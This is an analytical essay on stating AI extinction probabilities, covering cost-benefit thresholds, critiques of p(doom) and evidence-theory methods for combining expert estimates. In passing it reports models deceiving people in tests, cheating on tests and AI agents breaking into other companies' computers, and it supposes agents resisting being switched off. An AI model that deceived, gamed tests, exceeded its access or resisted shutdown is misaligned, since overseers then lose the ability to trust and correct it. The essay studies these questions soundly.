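People can compare a number with risks they already know. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses Covid-19 as a comparison. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response. Jones, a Stanford economist, doesn't claim that this was the right amount, but anyone who thought it reasonable should at least consider a similar sacrifice for an AI risk of similar size.

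Economists make such comparisons with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a minister's public lecture, explains that if people will pay a certain sum to avoid a one in 1,000 chance of death, the value of a statistical life is 1,000 times that sum. American agencies use a value of about $10 million.

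Now suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If *p* is the risk, the policy is worth *p* × 0.1 × $10 million to each person. It is worth having if this is more than it costs, so the lowest risk that justifies it is

*p* = cost per person / $1 million

A policy that costs each person $1,000 is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 0.1%, and one that costs $50,000 is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 5%.

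| Stated risk | Value per person of removing a tenth of it | Worth $1,000? | Worth $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $10 | no | no |
| 2% | $20,000 | yes | no |
| 17% | $170,000 | yes | yes |

A commenter on Richard Hanania's newsletter wrote that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction "prompt very similar policy responses". This is correct for the cheap policy but not for the expensive one. Two experts who argued about those figures on television would not help the minister decide on the cheap policy. The expert who says 0.001% disagrees with both of them about either policy, unless future generations count. If future generations matter about a hundred times as much as the people now alive, the cheap policy breaks even at 0.001%.

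In the table, every policy removes a tenth of the risk, whatever it costs. Jones makes the reduction depend on spending, and counts only people now alive. In his main example, spending can remove at most half of the risk. If the risk is 1%, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, and if it is 0.5%, the best choice is 8.3%. Under his simplified formula, it is best to spend nothing when the risk is below about 0.33%, because even the first dollar would reduce it too little. Nobody has measured how much spending reduces the risk, so these percentages are illustrations. Still, if Interconnects' "so low" meant 0.5%, the best safety budget in his main example would be enormous.

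A government might also have to decide whether to allow the technology at all. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate the largest chance of immediate extinction that a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. The limit depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. With a discount rate of 3%, it is 45% if the value falls slowly, 0.28% if it falls faster and about 0.001% if it falls faster still. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.0028 as a fraction, which is 0.28%.) Only a planner with the 45% limit would accept a risk of 2% or 17%.

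Longer lives could matter more than wealth. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) finds that people who would accept an extinction risk of 2% or less for faster growth alone might accept 25% if AI also halved death rates, because they care about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or AI.

These limits are the best reason for an expert to state the probability separately from any advice. AI researchers may know more than other people about the chance of disaster, but they have no special knowledge of how much danger the public should accept for wealth or a cure for cancer. If an expert says only that the risk is "unacceptable", listeners can't tell whether they disagree with her about AI or about what is worth risking.

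### Two ways to hear 10%

This arithmetic assumes that the speaker means the number as odds, a one in ten chance of extinction, which is how most people outside the laboratories hear it. Axios described another reading, in which the number is shorthand for something like "I have very little idea, and I can't rule it out."

Reading a 10% estimate as shorthand for "I don't know" fits badly with the theory that defenders of these numbers use. Astral Codex Ten argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a bent coin if nobody knows which way it is bent. On this account, someone who knew nothing about AI and extinction would have to say 50%. That is debatable, because a person who divided the future into extinction, disempowerment and prosperity might start from a third. But neither method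 gets from ignorance to 10%, so a person who arrives at 10% has judged that AI is far more dangerous than most inventions but will probably not kill everyone.

Experts' ignorance is also less reassuring than the shorthand defence implies. Suppose one in ten flights of an old aircraft has crashed. A new aircraft has never flown, and its engineers think there is an 80% chance that the design is sound and a 20% chance that it has a flaw that would crash half its flights. The risk on its first flight is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, so a passenger has as much reason to refuse the new aircraft as the old one. But tests might show that the new aircraft is sound, while more study of the old one would only confirm its record. So if the engineers are mostly guessing, they have a reason to test the new aircraft before anyone boards.

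The alarmed listener is therefore right about the most important part, which is that Hubinger meant his forecast literally. He said "earnestly believe" and "personally think". The listener may still wrongly assume that the number comes from something like crash records, or misunderstand which systems it covers. Newport's title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, goes too far in calling the forecast a threat, but he was right to take it seriously.

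Hinton's 10–20% is a harder case, because Axios reports that he attributes such figures to "gut feeling". A gut feeling can still be a real opinion about the odds, and one way to check is to ask the speaker whether he would mind if the newspaper printed 1% instead. If he would, he means the number as odds and shouldn't complain when people treat it that way. If he wouldn't, the number adds nothing to "I don't know", which the public understands.

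Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the same argument against all such estimates. It cites an investment strategist who told CNBC that it was 50/50 whether AI would destroy humanity by mid-century, a figure the average viewer would naturally take as the likelihood of the event. Astral Codex Ten had suggested that anyone who objects to the word "probability" could call the number a "shmrobability" and act on it in the same way. Cosmos Institute calls this having it both ways. It argues that the number is either a rough heuristic, which nobody should use in calculations, or a serious input to policy, which must meet the standards for one.

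This choice is too strict, because a rough number is enough to make a decision when every plausible value leads to the same answer, as 2% and 17% did for the $1,000 policy. But it is a fair criticism of anyone who cites 10% to justify a research budget, then calls the number shorthand when it alarms the public.

### False precision

*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2023) argues against rounding a figure like 17.42% to keep it from looking like a measurement. Someone whose best guess is 12% but who reports 10% understates the risk by a sixth, and the error carries into every calculation that uses the figure. Listeners also can't tell whether "10%" means exactly 10% or somewhere near it.

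Rounding distorts the smallest risks most. Both 0.28% and 0.001% become zero in whole percentages, although Growiec and Prettner's planners treat them very differently. Sceptics would do better to say "one in 350" or "one in 100,000".

A range shows an expert's uncertainty better than a single number does, but it can be too wide to use. In the comments on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, one reader assumes that these estimates are accurate to within a factor of ten, and another replies that this would put a 10% estimate between about 1% and 50%. (A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9, and dividing or multiplying those odds by ten gives 1 to 90 or 10 to 9.) The $1,000 policy is justified at every value in that range, so people can decide on it despite the uncertainty. But the $50,000 policy becomes worthwhile at 5%, which falls inside the range, so the range doesn't settle that decision, and each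 side will quote the end it prefers.

Lewis would keep the exact figure and say how much it might change with more work. For example, a forecaster could put the chance of a famine at 12% and add that five more hours of work would probably shift it by six percentage points. This works well when the forecaster has spent little time on the question. Hubinger has presumably thought about extinction for years, so five more hours would hardly change his estimate. By that measure his number would look reliable, even though nobody has the evidence to make it so.

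He could instead name the discoveries that would change his mind: "10%, but 3% if we learn to read a model's plans reliably, and 30% if models start designing their successors without us." These figures are invented, but a statement like this would give the public something to watch for. It would still cover only the changes the speaker can foresee, and Robins could hardly have predicted that he would reject his own method within a year. It is also long, and several early reports left out even Hubinger's much shorter remark that the risk from present models is low.

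## The case against giving the public probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who see AI as a normal technology, argue that governments shouldn't act on any of the probabilities because nobody has given a sceptic a reason to believe one figure over another. This objection is more basic than the complaint that the figures are rough, which defenders of stated probabilities accept while arguing that people can use them anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor first made their case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The newsletter reissued the essay with a new preface in autumn 2026, when p(doom) was getting more public attention than ever but, in their view, the estimates had become no more rigorous.

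### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasters should be asked for their evidence, just as two people would be if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. They see only three ways to justify a forecast: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. No reference class is uniquely correct, but in car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to forecast this way. No country had ever left the eurozone by 2015, but Tetlock points out that a forecaster estimating whether Greece would leave could still look at failed negotiations or at countries that had withdrawn from treaties. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the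 industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or to lose control of it. The estimate also depends largely on which class is chosen, since most species that ever lived have died out but humanity survived the industrial revolution.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate with asteroids. No asteroid has struck a human civilisation hard enough to end it, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Together these give a probability, and a sceptic can check each part. Astronomers can also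 use an asteroid's orbit to calculate the odds that it will hit Earth, as they did for 2024 YR4.

Scientists can estimate the risk from an asteroid because it is a purely physical system, whereas the risk from AI depends on what people invent and what governments do. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must perform about as many computations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption much shakier than anything in the asteroid model. The estimate also wouldn't show whether people could stay in control of such an AI.

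A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology also pointed out that astronomers can leave human action out of their estimate, so a government can then ask how much deflecting the asteroid would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that sells. Listeners therefore can't tell whether an expert who says 10% is assuming that the world will act on the warning. Amodei at least tells them that this assumption matters by distinguishing a right path from a wrong one.

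That leaves judgement as a basis for the estimates. Experts often know more than they can explain, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that sound intuition must still come from past cases or from an understanding of how the thing works. They call subjective probabilities that have neither basis "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also point to the spread of estimates in a 2022 tournament, where a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100.

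The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws the same conclusion from the spread of estimates. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her as saying that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". But the spread shows only that most of the estimates must be far off, not that all are equally bad. Véliz thinks the superforecasters, who gave much lower figures than some other groups, are probably closer to the truth, though she has no reference class for that opinion either.

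### Whether a track record would help

People trust many forecasters whose methods they don't understand because those forecasters have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this trust shouldn't extend to unrelated subjects. In their example, if a brilliant election forecaster announced an alien landing without evidence, nobody should believe it. They also argue that an ordinary track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers.

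Their proof compares two imaginary forecasters. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. Each gets a score equal to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If ε is the lowest probability G will give, and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G's average loss per forecast is about

ε × ε/4 = ε²/4

The first ε is the share of events that G gets wrong, and ε/4 is the average loss on each of those. With a floor of 1%, the loss averages only 0.000025 per forecast. Luck moves the average score over *N* forecasts by roughly √(0.1/*N*), so F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to come out ahead reliably. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, F would need about a trillion.

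These totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough. Only the 1,000 or so where G said 1% would matter. G's answers imply that ten of those events should happen, but only about five would. A tournament limited to rare events could therefore catch an exaggerator, and Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such errors "empirically undetectable". But a forecaster who passed that test would have shown skill at predicting rare floods or bank failures, and the objection about aliens would still apply.

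Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by waiting for the deadline, but Harford sees a partial solution. The AI forecasters in Tetlock's project also predict smaller disasters caused by AI, such as the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and people can check whether those happen. Their value as evidence about extinction risk depends on the cause. A thousand deaths from a faulty AI medical device would be weak evidence about superintelligence, while a thousand deaths caused by agents that resisted being switched off would be strong evidence.

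Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, for which forecasters can build a track record. A good record would support an expert's estimate of when superintelligence might arrive, but it would lend little support to an estimate of what superintelligence would do.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

A government that acts on a forecast imposes rules that other people have to obey. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy owes its citizens reasons they can examine, and may not limit their freedom because of a disputed belief that reasonable people could reject.

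Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Most of the burden would fall on the companies and researchers who use such models. A minister who told them that an expert at Anthropic puts the risk of extinction at 10% would have given them nothing to examine.

The demand for reasons is stricter because even a small probability can greatly change the result of a cost-benefit calculation. With billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk could justify a vast increase in spending or a halt to AI development. If the calculation also includes everyone who might have lived in the future, almost any probability would justify such measures. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God.

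The legitimacy argument is convincing against a bare number, but it doesn't explain why only governments owe people reasons. A chemical company that builds a plant beside a town imposes a risk on people who didn't choose it, and they may ask the company to show that the plant is safe. If Hubinger is right, everyone alive is in the townspeople's position. Véliz told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions, and compared the situation to the 2008 financial crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions because restrictions limit freedom. That is a defensible political view, but someone who thinks the companies are endangering other people could use the same principle to put the burden on the companies.

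Narayanan and Kapoor want the people who hear extinction probabilities, especially policymakers, to know that no validated method produced them, which is a narrower claim than some of their readers assume. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI development. In the preface to the reissue, they write that forecasters don't intend to mislead anyone and that they themselves aren't trying to make safety advocates give up numbers. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan includes existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and is glad that people are researching them.

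### Borrowed authority

Other critics do want experts to stop giving probabilities. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and assume it is an expert estimate. During the Covid-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but nobody has similar evidence for AI extinction. Gold, who builds computing infrastructure for AI, wants people who work on AI to keep warning the public and explaining what could go wrong, but without invented numbers. He agrees with the software engineer Bryan Cantrill that it is irresponsible for technologists to spread this kind of fear.

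Gold also points out that Hubinger only left university in 2019. This argument is weaker, because Hinton has worked on neural networks for about half a century and gives a similar figure. A longer career can't provide the relevant expertise if that expertise doesn't exist.

The journalist Amanda Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that the public has to trust the expert's reputation because there is no method to trust. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) explains why listeners might not realise that the method is missing. Most expert probabilities people hear, such as the odds of rain or of surviving an operation, come from a known procedure. Valentine imagines a financial adviser who tells a client that her portfolio has a 0.05% chance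 of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere, because she had reasonably assumed the adviser had done a calculation.

This version of the objection doesn't depend on Hubinger's age or qualifications, and defenders of candour should find it hard to dismiss. They think it is deceptive to choose true words that will leave a false impression. An expert who says 10%, knowing the audience will take it for a calculated result, also leaves a false impression unless they explain that it isn't one.

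It is less clear how often listeners are fooled. A commentator in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compared the exchange of probabilities to a late-night conversation in a dormitory, but still took the warnings seriously. The percentages seem to have made the speakers less credible to him.

Articles can also attach the wrong deadline to a probability. Shendruk and The Irish Times both reported Hubinger's figure as a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, but Hubinger had allowed ten years. The end of the decade was Coxon's deadline. Although both articles encouraged readers to be careful with such forecasts, this error made Hubinger's forecast more alarming.

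### Probabilities for events without precedent

Molly Hickman wrote the most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she had a professional interest in the question. Hickman accepts that many serious risks have no clear reference class. To forecast nuclear escalation, for example, people can draw on one war in which a country used nuclear weapons and several close calls. She quotes the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compared the task to predicting the 2024 American election using only results from before 1804. Acton still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, because forecasters can ask how much the danger would rise if, say, Ukraine tried to retake Crimea.

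Hickman's main example uses probabilities to show how much two people who disagree about AI would learn from the same event. One puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, and the chance of an AI cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. The other puts the risk at 10% and the chance of the attack at 80%. If the attack happens, the first person's estimate of extinction risk rises to one in a thousand. The second person's rises only to 10.2%, because she already expected such an attack.

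But the first person's numbers don't fit together. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction, already gives a risk of

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, which is ten times the risk this person started with. (Hickman describes the change as tenfold. A tenfold rise would take the estimate to only one in 100,000 after the attack, which would be consistent.) The slip helps her case, because nobody could have found it if the person had called the risk "negligible" before the attack and "worrying" after it. So numbers can expose a muddled view even where there are no past cases. They can't show that a consistent view is correct, and that was Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

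Hickman also describes how forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. In the same period, Foreign Policy published an article saying Russia probably wouldn't attack, and Al Jazeera published one saying it wouldn't. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence for forecasting in general, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept. But history has many examples of invasions, and the forecasters learned within three months whether they were right.

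Estimates of extinction risk that are consistently too high or too low might still be useful for showing whether the risk is rising. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who studies forecasting, compares extinction forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. He thinks policy disagreements are much harder to discuss without a common set of probabilities. But economists can correct their surveys because they learn the true inflation rate every month, whereas nobody can check how far the extinction estimates are off.

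### Uncertainty in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor end their essay by urging governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Several readers of AI as Normal Technology asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. Hickman asked how much restrictions would increase it.

The same difficulty appears in *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 essay that sets out their general view. They write that they haven't tried to quantify probabilities, but they present a slow transition under human control as the "median outcome", which is a claim about likelihood. They support it with the history of earlier technologies. They accept that such history can provide qualitative lessons, but then they must also allow other people to draw alarming lessons from the extinction of animals.

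Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice has a similar problem. They recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", such as measures that make society more generally resilient. This rules out any policy that is worthwhile only if the risk is real. A family that followed this rule would never buy a smoke alarm, because an alarm is a waste of money in a house that can't burn down. One reader defended Narayanan and Kapoor by replying that stopping AI might have enormous downsides, which alarmed people tend to leave out. That is a fair point, but a government can't weigh those downsides against the danger without some view of how likely the danger is. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* also disputes that anyone can put "speculative risk" in its own category and give it less priority.

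Another reader imagined that a spaceship full of giant aliens had actually landed. Nobody would have data on how dangerous the aliens were, but people would expect the government to keep them away from the public until it knew more. This seems right and compatible with the legitimacy principle, because citizens could see the spaceship. A government that wanted to restrict AI could similarly point to things people can examine, such as agents breaking into other companies' computers or models cheating on their tests. Opponents could then dispute what those events mean. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an expert's personal probability is a poor justification for a costly law, but they haven't shown that a government needs a reliable probability to justify one.

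### Warning people without a number

The objection about borrowed authority applies to an expert who posts a probability on X, but the legitimacy argument doesn't, because she isn't restricting anyone's freedom. She could follow Gold's advice and give no number, but she would still have to convey how large she thinks the danger is. Nobody can estimate the risk of an alien invasion either, and governments sensibly ignore it. If she says only that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI, listeners may conclude that it is just as negligible.

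Valentine considers several alternatives and finds a problem with each. "A small but serious chance" leaves out the expert's estimate. The median from a survey of researchers is accurate but isn't the speaker's own opinion. Refusing to give a number while calling the risk "way, way too high" tells people hardly anything. An expert could also explain that there are no good models and that researchers disagree about basic assumptions, then say she would answer 20% if forced to. Valentine thinks this works until somebody quotes only the 20%.

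Numbers don't always convey the size of the danger either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use her remark to show that people interpret the same figure in very different ways. But they too relied on a number to express their disagreement with her, saying that 15% is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies a figure of around 0.015%.

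They would still prefer experts to "cut the charade of quantification". They praise the bluntness of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, although they strongly disagree with it. The statement, which many AI researchers and executives signed, gives no probability and calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison shows how seriously the signatories take the danger without suggesting that anyone has measured it, but it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

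Even an accurate probability can leave out what people most need to know. Harford retells the story of a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the planners hadn't considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, someone who learned that the risk of extinction was exactly 10% still wouldn't know what to guard against.

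*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay in AI as Normal Technology, suggests that better evidence alone is unlikely to get experts a hearing. It cites a 2019 report that warned of a pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, but governments did little. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 also got far less attention than Coxon's resignation. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that warnings like his are sincere but wrong, and that they harm the cause of AI safety. But Coxon's post contained no percentage, and it drew far more views than Hubinger's, which did. This single comparison suggests that speakers can follow Gold's advice without losing their audience.

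It may still deprive that audience of the speaker's opinion. An expert who wants to share it could put the caveat next to the number: "My guess is 10%, and nobody knows how to calculate it." This is short enough to quote whole, and it corrects the false impression Valentine describes. But the audience can't tell from the word "guess" whether the speaker has some evidence for the figure or almost none, so the security researcher Andrew Lohn would report the evidence and the ignorance separately.

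## The case for reporting evidence and ignorance separately

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, wants experts to give three numbers: one for the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, one for the evidence that it won't, and one for what they don't know. He wrote the brief at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre, for an audience of policymakers. He objects to relying on probability alone because probability works best for chance, and most uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he is comfortable putting numbers on this kind of uncertainty.

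Tests of current models reduce that ignorance only a little. Lohn cites one study in which models kept up a deception 85% of the time, and another in which they recommended tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Those percentages describe chance, since anyone can rerun the tests and count the results. But nobody knows when a model would deceive people outside a test, or how far a government would defer to a model's advice in a real crisis.

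### A die with three hidden faces

Suppose a player has seen three faces of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. She knows nothing about the other three faces and wants to know how confident she should be of rolling a star.

At least one of the six faces has a star, so she knows that at least 1/6 of rolls will give a star. In evidence theory, the branch of mathematics that Lohn uses, this is her Belief in a star. Two faces are blank, so if all the hidden faces had stars, 4/6 of rolls would give one. This is the Plausibility of a star. To get a probability, she has to guess what the hidden faces look like. One of the three faces she has seen has a star, so if the same proportion of the hidden faces have stars, the probability is 1/3.

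Lohn writes this state of knowledge as a triplet, [C, N, I]. For AI risk, C is the expert's certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is the certainty that there won't, and I is ignorance. They add up to 1, and

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], with a star standing in for the catastrophe, and the last formula gives (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3. If the player turned over the hidden faces, ignorance (I) would fall to zero and all three measures would be equal.

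Her Belief in a star is 1/6, but her Belief in a blank is 2/6 because she has seen only two blank faces. In ordinary probability, if she assigned 1/6 to a star, she would have to assign 5/6 to a blank.

### Opposite evidence behind the same 25%

Two imaginary experts, Elena and Felix, both put the probability of catastrophe at 25%. Elena's triplet is [0.25, 0.75, 0] and Felix's is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]:

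0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25

Elena claims to know everything relevant. She gives catastrophe a 25% chance, like one face of a four-sided die, and its Plausibility is also 25%. Felix has almost no evidence, and the little he has runs three to one against catastrophe. But he can rule out so little that its Plausibility is 99.7%. If a minister asked whether to pay for more research, Elena would have to say that it couldn't change her estimate, while Felix would expect it to change his a great deal.

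Experts can also agree about the evidence for catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. Lohn shows this with two estimates from one study, 0.1% from a sceptical group and 25% from a concerned group. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] give those two probabilities, but both have a Belief of 0.05%. Two people with these triplets would disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that the real groups had these triplets, and he thinks their arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed.

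The formula for probability has a serious weakness because it leaves out ignorance. An expert with slight evidence for catastrophe and none against it might give the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85], which Lohn uses elsewhere in the brief. The formula gives 0.15 / 0.15, or 100%. If the expert found a little evidence against catastrophe and moved 0.05 from ignorance to N, the probability would drop to 75%. The formula makes sense only if the known part of a question resembles the unknown part, as it would if the player had seen three faces of the die at random. Safety researchers look for dangerous behaviour, so evidence about AI risk is not a random sample.

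### Combining experts who disagree

A government will usually hear from several experts. Lohn imagines two who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen, and asks how an analyst should treat the remaining 85% and 80%, which could represent ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe.

The usual way to combine independent sources is Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. Where both experts point to catastrophe, the product counts towards catastrophe. It also does so where one points to catastrophe and the other is ignorant, because ignorance contradicts nothing. Where one points to catastrophe and the other to safety, the product is conflict. If both experts claim to know everything, the conflict is

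K = 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

One expert assigns a weight of 0.15 to catastrophe and 0.85 to safety, while another assigns 0.20 and 0.80. Their combined weight is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 on safety, which leaves a conflict, K, of 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − K, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance instead, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] for catastrophe, safety and ignorance. An analyst who only partly trusts the experts can also discount their weights before combining them. At 30% reliability, the second expert's [0.20, 0.80, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.70].

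| What the analyst assumes about the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is all ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| It is all evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| It is all evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, but experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, but experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
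| As above, but experts judge the same evidence | logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The experts gave the same two numbers in every row. The results differ because the analyst had to guess what the experts meant by them, so an analyst can't turn an expert's published p(doom) into a triplet without asking the expert.

Whether the experts' evidence is independent matters even more. Suppose ten colleagues have read the same papers and each assigns 15% to catastrophe. If they assign the other 85% to ignorance, Dempster's rule treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence and raises Belief to 1 − 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or 80%. If they assign it to evidence against catastrophe, the same rule lowers Belief to about one in 34 million. Both results are absurd, because the colleagues are all relying on the same papers. Logarithmic pooling, which Lohn suggests for experts who interpret the same evidence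 differently, works more like an average and would leave the colleagues at 15%. It is usually the better method for AI researchers, who read much of the same work and often talk to one another.

### Two doctors and a brain tumour

Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, devised the best-known counterexample to Dempster's rule. One doctor thinks a patient has meningitis with probability 0.99 and a brain tumour with probability 0.01. Another thinks it is concussion with probability 0.99 and a tumour with probability 0.01. The only diagnosis on which they overlap is the tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict, which the rule discards:

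Belief in a tumour = 0.0001 / (1 − 0.9999) = 1

Combining the two doctors' opinions gives the result that the patient certainly has a brain tumour, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calls this a "dictatorial result" because a trivial agreement overrides everything else the doctors said.

Defenders of the rule blame the way Zadeh modelled the case. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistical software package, cites Rolf Haenni's 2005 reply making this argument. The first doctor gave concussion a probability of zero, which ruled it out completely, and the second did the same for meningitis. If both doctors are infallible, only the tumour is left, and multiplying their probabilities in the ordinary Bayesian way gives the same answer. The guide instead assumes that at least one doctor is right. The Belief that the patient has either meningitis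 or concussion is then 98%, and the Plausibility of a tumour is 2%.

Discounting, one of the remedies in *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022), also works. If each doctor is 90% reliable, Belief in the tumour falls from 100% to about 1%, and meningitis and concussion get 47% each. Since no doctor is infallible, this largely answers Zadeh's example. But it also shows how much a result can depend on whether someone wrote down zero or a very small number.

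With only two outcomes, catastrophe or none, the rule goes wrong in a less obvious way. Yampolskiy's 99.99% and an imaginary sceptic's 0.01% conflict almost completely. If neither admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule discards the conflict and returns [0.5, 0.5, 0], the same result it would give for two experts who were certain that the odds were even. Yager's rule returns [0.0001, 0.0001, 0.9998], which at least shows that something is unresolved. But two people who knew almost nothing could produce the same triplet, so the minister couldn't tell whether the experts strongly disagreed or knew very little.

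Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, would not combine such experts. They picture each source as a column in a table and allow combination only if the columns can be filled in without contradiction. If one expert marks catastrophe in 15 of 100 possible futures, the other marks it in 20, and neither leaves any future open, they must contradict each other in at least five. By this test, even the estimates in Lohn's mild disagreement, 15% and 20%, can't be combined when both experts claim full knowledge. After the 30% discount they can be, because each expert leaves 70 futures open. Experts' guesses are not records of a hundred futures, so the test may be too strict. But like the example of the doctors, it suggests that the analyst should establish what the experts don't know before combining their estimates.

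### Acting on a triplet

A minister who has Felix's triplet still has to decide what to do. The $50,000 policy from the earlier example is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 5%. Felix's Belief of 0.1% is far below that, and his Plausibility of 99.7% is far above it. Bayesians object that she can't decide without settling on some probability between the two, whether or not she admits it.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped make Bayesian methods standard in AI, raised this objection long before the argument about p(doom). Lohn quotes *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), where Pearl agrees that Belief and Plausibility offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in his next sentence Pearl argues that the methods for turning this evidence into decisions can't use that richness.

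His main example is a bet. Mary has made a sandwich, either ham or turkey, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter tosses a fair coin to choose his guess, so Paul has a 50% chance of winning whatever is in the sandwich. But Paul's Belief in winning is zero, because while the filling is unknown, neither heads nor tails guarantees a win. Once he learns the filling, whether it is ham or turkey, one side of the coin guarantees a win and his Belief rises to 1/2. If Paul priced the bet by Belief, he would sell it for a dollar, look at the sandwich and pay hundreds of dollars to buy the bet back, even though looking had not changed his chances. A gambler or a minister needs the chance that a claim is true, and Belief gives only the chance that the evidence proves it.

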